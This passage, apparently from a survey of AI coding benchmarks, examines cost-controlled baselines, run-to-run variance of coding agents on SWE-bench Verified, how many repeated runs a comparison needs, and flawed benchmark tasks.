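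For comparison, the Princeton team built three much simpler systems, which stop as soon as a program passes the visible examples:

- **Retry** asks the same model up to five times at temperature 0, where repeated answers can still differ.
- **Warming** also makes up to five attempts, but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5.
- **Escalation** starts with the cheap model Llama-3 8B and moves to GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and finally GPT-4 when a program fails.

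They ran each system five times on all 164 HumanEval problems, using a version of the benchmark with visible examples for every problem. The costs are for one complete run.

| System | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest run | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | 92.1–94.5% | $6.36 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | 92.1–93.9% | $2.45 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | 91.4–92.7% | $2.51 |
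| LDB, GPT-4 writing and GPT-3.5 debugging | 91.0% | 89.0–92.1% | $2.19 |
| GPT-4, one answer | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% | $1.93 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | 84.1–85.4% | $0.27 |

Warming matched the best agent's score at less than 40% of its cost. It cost only 27% more than asking GPT-4 once, because it retries only the problems where a program fails the examples. LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and scored lower. Results with the June 2023 versions of the OpenAI models were similar, with warming at 90.6%, LDB at 91.2% and a single GPT-4 answer at 86.5%.

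These results are good evidence that the agents' published scores don't establish the value of debugging or reflection, but weaker evidence that such methods are useless. Warming failed on only about 11 problems, so no agent could have beaten it by more than 6.8 points. Kapoor and colleagues leave the question open and suggest that elaborate methods may help on harder tasks.

They also found that the published comparisons used different problems and tests. The LATS developers dropped four problems, three of them because they had no visible examples, and checked some programs against only part of the hidden tests. The incomplete tests alone added about three points. The published score of 94.4% corresponds to 151 of the remaining 160 problems, and counting the four dropped problems as failures would lower it to 92.1%. The Reflexion developers dropped three problems without reporting it. For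 its best published score, 95.1%, LDB was supposed to start from programs written by GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 had written them.

The least reliable score was the LDB paper's baseline of 75.0% for GPT-4 alone. The paper reported 89.6% for LDB, with GPT-4 writing the code and GPT-3.5 debugging it, an apparent gain of 14.6 points. In the reproduction, GPT-4 alone scored 89.6% and LDB scored 91.0%, a gain of 1.4 points. The newer model doesn't explain the smaller gain, because the gain was only 2.2 points with the June 2023 versions.

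Some later agent papers do report cost. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on designing software specifications, plots the scores of 23 agents against their average cost per task and marks the eight on the Pareto frontier, which no other agent beats on both measures. Score and cost had a rank correlation of 0.80, so a ranking by score alone would partly be a ranking by spending. Claude Opus 5.5, which appears at several levels of reasoning effort, scored 0.447 out of 1 at the highest level and 0.274 at a lower one that cost a tenth as much, so a table that listed only the model's name could contain either score.

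### What counts as a fair match

The simplest rule is to give every system the same number of samples. This works well for two models that each write one program per request, and the result doesn't change when prices do. The rule works badly for agents, because one answer from the warming system can involve five requests to the model. Counting requests instead doesn't solve the problem, because GPT-4's single answers in the HumanEval experiment cost roughly 40 times as much as GPT-3.5's. Song and colleagues found that smaller models could match or beat GPT-4-Turbo when they generated several answers and a selection method picked the best, so comparing systems at equal sample counts can understate what a cheaper model could do for the same money.

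Kapoor and colleagues argue for controlling cost, even in research where expense doesn't matter, because otherwise simple retrying can be mistaken for a new idea. One of their arguments is that developers can mix existing systems. For example, a developer could randomly send 76% of HumanEval problems to warming and the rest to escalation. This would cost $1.93, the same as getting one GPT-4 answer per problem, and score about 91.2% on average, compared with GPT-4's 89.6%. A new agent is therefore an improvement only if it scores higher than the best mixture available at the same cost.

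Prices are an awkward measure for science because they change. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens, and the April 2024 version cost $10. Kapoor and colleagues accept this objection for research on models, where they suggest holding something like training compute constant. They don't accept it for a company choosing a product, because the company pays in dollars and substitute measures can mislead it. For example, Mistral compared models by the number of parameters active for each token, which made Mixtral 8x7B look about as cheap as Llama 2 13B, although one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the number of input and output tokens so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

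Others prefer to compare each system at its best settings. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) supports this view with results from two multiple-choice tests. Changing the prompt style moved some scores by more than 20%, and the best style differed between models, so any single prompt favors some models over others. Xue and colleagues instead used one setting for all models, which affects at least one ranking. Their 4B model, after training on 50 billion tokens, scored 54.9% on HumanEval, above the 44.5% they measured for Dream-7B but below the 57.9% that Dream-7B's developers published.

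Using the same sampling settings for every model is better for studying how a change in training affects otherwise similar models. Using each system's best settings is more relevant to someone who will tune the system before using it, but the comparison is fair only if every system gets the same tuning effort, preferably on problems that aren't used for scoring. The most informative way to test whether an agent design improves on its underlying model is to compare it with the same model given the same visible tests and simple retries up to the same cost.

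## Repeated runs of coding agents

A coding agent searches files, edits code, runs commands and reads the results over many steps before it submits a change. SWE-bench Verified tests such agents on 500 real GitHub issues. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the issues come from 12 open-source Python repositories, and professional developers screened them for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. The agent receives the issue text and the codebase, but not the tests. Its change succeeds only if it passes both the tests that fail until the issue is fixed and the tests that already passed and should still pass.

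A HumanEval problem requires one short function, whereas an attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task can use hundreds of thousands of tokens. Each attempt still either passes or fails, so pass@1, pass@k and the formulas for their noise apply unchanged.

### Why one run per task became usual

The largest study of repeated runs is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). It traces the practice of scoring agents on a single run to code generation. Agent researchers adopted pass@1 from benchmarks like HumanEval, but most ran each task once and reported the share solved. OpenAI did this when it introduced SWE-bench Verified, using a single seed for each agent program it tried. The public leaderboard also holds one result per task for each submission.

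Cost is probably a large part of the reason. The 60,000 attempts that Bjarnason and colleagues collected used 25.58 billion tokens and 1.88 million tool calls (commands that the model issues and the surrounding program carries out). Each attempt averaged about 426,000 tokens and 31 tool calls, so one pass through the 500 tasks used about 213 million tokens.

### Ten runs of twelve configurations

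Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models. Qwen3-32B is a general open model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further for agentic coding, and Devstral-2 is a 123-billion-parameter coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and feed the results back to it. They built the first, nano-agent, to be minimal. The second, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers had used it in training. They ran each model in each scaffold ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend and ten times at temperature 0. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the single-run scores.

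| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 23.9% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% ± 1.2 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 34.9% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.6, for example, scored 21.4% in one run and 26.4% in another. These ranges are wider than the typical error of one run, since ten draws from a normal distribution span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, and more runs would widen them.

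Scores were no steadier at temperature 0, because of the rounding and server load described earlier. In all six pairs, the standard deviation at temperature 0 was at least as large as at the recommended setting. Bjarnason and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, but ten runs are too few to show a real increase. The twelve published standard deviations do not differ significantly under Bartlett's test for unequal variances (p is about 0.3), and their pooled value is 1.4 points.

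At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview's score also fell, by 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's hardly changed.

### How identical attempts diverge

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of attempts at the same task token by token to find where they first differed. In nano-agent, the median DeepSWE-preview pair differed by the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and by the 56th at temperature 0. In every case they plot, the first difference came within the first 1% of the attempt.

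In one example, the task was to change Django, a framework for building websites, so that programmers could loop directly over a `Paginator` object, which splits a long list into pages. Qwen3-32B attempted it twice in nano-agent at temperature 0, and the first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical. At token 94, one attempt planned to search for the `Paginator` class and the other planned to check the Django source code. The first attempt then searched a single file whose location it had assumed. It found the right file but failed because it inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the syntax. The second attempt searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code, put the method in the right place and passed.

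In an agent, a small difference in wording can change the first command, then its output, and then everything that follows. Bjarnason and colleagues infer that longer attempts amplify the variation. The Django case shows how this could happen, but it is one chosen pair, and the scores show no extra noise. Wang's Beta model, which describes ordinary benchmarks with one short answer per problem, predicts an average standard deviation of 1.4 points for 500 problems at these success rates, the same as the agents' pooled figure.

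The ten runs also give pass@5 and pass^5, the chance that all five attempts succeed:

| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

DeepSWE-preview solves about 172 tasks in an average run. With five attempts, it would solve about 265 at least once but only about 78 every time. Devstral-2 gained the most from five attempts, 24.9 points, in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. That brings it to about 60%, close to the 63.8% it reaches on one attempt in nano-agent. This means the model could still solve many of the tasks in R2E-Gym, but much less reliably than in nano-agent.

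### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a tester runs two agents n times each and compares their average scores. If one run has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The difference is significant at p < 0.05 if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To get a significant result 80% of the time, the true gain Δ has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So Δ must be at least 2.80 × σ√(2/n), which rearranges to

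n ≥ 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)²

With σ = 1.5 points and a true gain of 2 points, this gives 2 × 2.1² = 8.8, or nine runs of each agent. Halving the gain to 1 point quadruples the requirement to 35.3, or 36 runs. Bjarnason and colleagues tabulate the result for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they measured:

| True gain | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
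| 1 point | 8 runs per agent | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing single runs does poorly by this standard. At σ = 1.5, it would detect a true 2-point gain about 16% of the time, and the worse agent would score higher about 17% of the time.

Planning with the σ = 0.7 column is risky because that figure is the lowest of twelve noisy estimates, and the true value for that agent may well be higher. If a tester planned eight runs to detect a 1-point gain and σ was really 1.4, the chance of detecting it would be 30% instead of 80%.

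The formula also assumes that the tester already knows σ. In that case, with two runs per agent and σ = 1.5, a 5-point gain would be significant 91% of the time. A tester who has to estimate σ from the four total scores needs a t-test to account for the extra uncertainty, and the gain would then be significant only 45% of the time. Estimating σ from the results on individual tasks, as described earlier, avoids most of this drop.

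### From these 500 tasks to other tasks

The required-runs table accounts only for prediction noise, since all ten runs use the same 500 tasks. A tester who follows it can conclude that one agent is better on SWE-bench Verified, but must also account for data noise to conclude that the agent is better at fixing software in general.

For some comparisons the difference is small. Wang reports a paired standard error of 1.9 points on SWE-bench Verified for checkpoints of models in training, of which data noise accounts for 0.22. Subtracting the data-noise variance and dividing the resulting standard error by √2 leaves 1.3 points of prediction noise per model, close to the 1.4 from Bjarnason and colleagues' agents. On the 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, Wang's paired standard error is 1.5 points and the data noise is 0.25.

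If two agents were as closely related as Wang's checkpoints, adding 0.22 points of data noise would lower the chance of detecting a 2-point gain with nine runs from 80% to about 77%. For a 1-point gain with 36 runs, the chance would fall from 80% to 67%.

Agents built by different teams probably differ more in which tasks they tend to fail. Wang's HumanEval results implied a paired data variance of roughly 0.02 to 0.07, which would be 0.6 to 1.2 points of data noise on 500 tasks. If the data noise were 1 point, a comparison on those 500 tasks would detect a true 2-point advantage on tasks of this kind only about half the time, even with unlimited runs.

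Averaging helps most when the systems being compared are closely related, because pairing has already removed almost all of their data noise. Wang compared two training runs that began at the same checkpoint. With one answer per task, the paired difference on SWE-bench Verified was 1.7 standard errors. After averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, it was 3.5. If prediction noise were the only noise, five times as many answers would raise the difference from 1.7 to 3.8 standard errors, so the gain was close to the maximum possible. However, the average describes a stretch of training rather than any single checkpoint.

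The public leaderboard does not average over repeated runs. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu, et al., 2026) analyzed the published results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Among the top thirty, a sign test found no significant difference within any of the 29 pairs of submissions adjacent in rank. The median pair differed by one task in total score but disagreed on 61 tasks, each solved by only one of the two submissions. With 61 disagreements, a lead would have to be at least 17 tasks, or 3.4 percentage points, to be significant. Some of the disagreements are due to luck, but the share is unknown because each submission has only one answer per task.

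Five combinations of model and scaffold appear on the leaderboard more than once. The gap between a combination's highest and lowest scores ranged from 13 to 116 tasks, with a median of 27 tasks, or 5.4 points. These gaps are too large to come from prediction noise alone, since two runs with a standard deviation of 1.4 points typically differ by less than 2 points. Liu and colleagues point out that a scaffold can change between submissions while keeping its name.

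### Repeated trials in 2026

Some recent work repeats identical runs to check whether a change matters. *Escalate on Failure* (Hudes, 2026), a preliminary report on models running on a single workstation, describes an open model that first tries a programming exercise in a fast mode and switches to a slower reasoning mode if its programs keep failing the tests. The benchmark, Aider Polyglot, has 225 exercises in six languages. Each schedule of attempts stops as soon as a program passes the benchmark's tests, so its score resembles pass@k more than pass@1.

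Hudes first allowed four fast attempts and then four reasoning attempts, which solved 216 exercises. Switching after two fast attempts solved 220 in one run, including all 216 that the first schedule had solved, but 216 in a second run. Two runs of the original schedule solved 216 and 215, and nine exercises changed outcome between them. By the formula for flipped results given earlier, nine flips imply a standard deviation of 0.9 points, or about two exercises. Hudes therefore claims no gain in accuracy from switching sooner.

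The study also repeated one experiment 15 times without planning to, because every run used the same settings, at temperature 0, for its first two attempts. The share of exercises solved within those two attempts ranged from 71.1% to 79.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A tester comparing two schedules on this score could easily have found a difference of several points, even though the settings were identical.

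The main result, that reasoning mode helps, is better supported. The 12 runs of one model with escalation each solved 215 to 222 of the 225 exercises, while the fast-only run, with ten attempts, solved 205. Each escalation run solved 12 to 17 exercises that the fast-only run had failed, and failed at most four that the fast-only run had solved. The evidence is still limited because Hudes ran the fast-only baseline just once and used the same 225 exercises to choose when to switch modes.

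Laboratories have also begun to report averages. Digital Applied (2026), a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, states that Anthropic averaged scores over five trials unless it noted otherwise. On SWE-bench Verified, Fable 5 scored 95% and Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%. Under the Beta model, the difference between two five-run averages at those scores would have a standard error of about 0.5 points from chance alone, so the 6.4-point gap is far outside prediction noise. For competitors' models, Anthropic used the scores reported by their developers. Averaging over five trials doesn't correct for differences in scaffold and settings between those reports.

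The number of repeats still varies widely. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways to compare coding agents, reports that the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five trials per task and that the DeepSWE benchmark uses four. *EvoWeb* ran closed models three times but open models once, so its estimates of spread cover only the closed ones. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) ran each agent 20 times on each original task, but on only 54 tasks, and it states that its error bars cover only variation between runs on those tasks.

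### Errors that repetition cannot remove

If a task's tests are wrong, every run repeats the same error. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out suspicious tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) broken, and a group of software engineers, working separately, judged 249 (34.1%) broken.

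Correct solutions fail when tests require details that the description never mentions, or when the description is incomplete or misleading. Other tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. The engineers found this problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the other review. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full benchmark, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The lower figure is compatible with OpenAI's, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

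Averaging over repeated runs can't correct for tests that reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task in which the agent must make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is not named in the task description. An agent that writes a correct solution under another name will fail in every run, while one that has memorized the original fix will pass every time.

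The best scores on both benchmarks are now so high that they must include solutions to flawed tasks. The top result on SWE-Bench Pro in OpenAI's audit was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of that score come from them. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 suspicious tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500. Fable 5 scored 95%, or 475 tasks, so it must have solved at least 57 of the 82. A strong model may infer some unstated requirements from the rest of the codebase. It may also have seen the fixes in training, since OpenAI probed three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that all of them could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. The average of five trials doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

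Repeated runs can still help find broken tasks. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks for review because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. If a flaw makes every agent fail a task every time, removing the task saves the cost of running it without changing the statistical power of a comparison, because the task adds neither a difference between agents nor noise.

### What more runs are worth

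Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU hours to run Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview, or roughly 44 hours per run of 500 tasks. At that rate, comparing two such agents with nine runs each would take about 790 hours, and looking for a 1-point difference with 36 runs each would take about 3,150 hours. They acknowledge that this is an obstacle for university groups like theirs, but argue that choosing the wrong research direction would waste more resources.

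The expense of repeated runs is easier to justify when small differences matter. Someone deciding whether to keep a change to an agent may need to detect a 1-point gain, because several such gains add up, whereas a company choosing between two agents that differ by 1 point may care more about price. When the gap is 10 points, one run of each agent is usually enough to show which is better on the benchmark's tasks, and any further compute would be better used on different tasks.

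Measuring the noise once and reusing the estimate reduces the number of runs needed. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) found noise floors for pass@1 of 0.87 to 4.00 points on sets of 100 or 200 tasks, then ran 15 modified versions of the agents once each and judged the changes against those floors. This assumes that a modification doesn't alter the spread, which the study checked by running nine of the modified versions three times each. However, the modified agent's single run keeps its full noise. With σ = 1.5 points, a true gain would have to be at least 4.2 points for an 80% chance of detection, no matter how many times the original agent was run.

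A team that only wants a good result on its own task may need far fewer runs than a team that wants to rank agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Results typically varied more between runs of the same combination than between the averages of the six combinations. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and separating the agents reliably would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each. But three runs of one agent reliably gave a better program than a single run when programs that broke the task's rules were rejected and the best of the rest was chosen on a separate set of flights.
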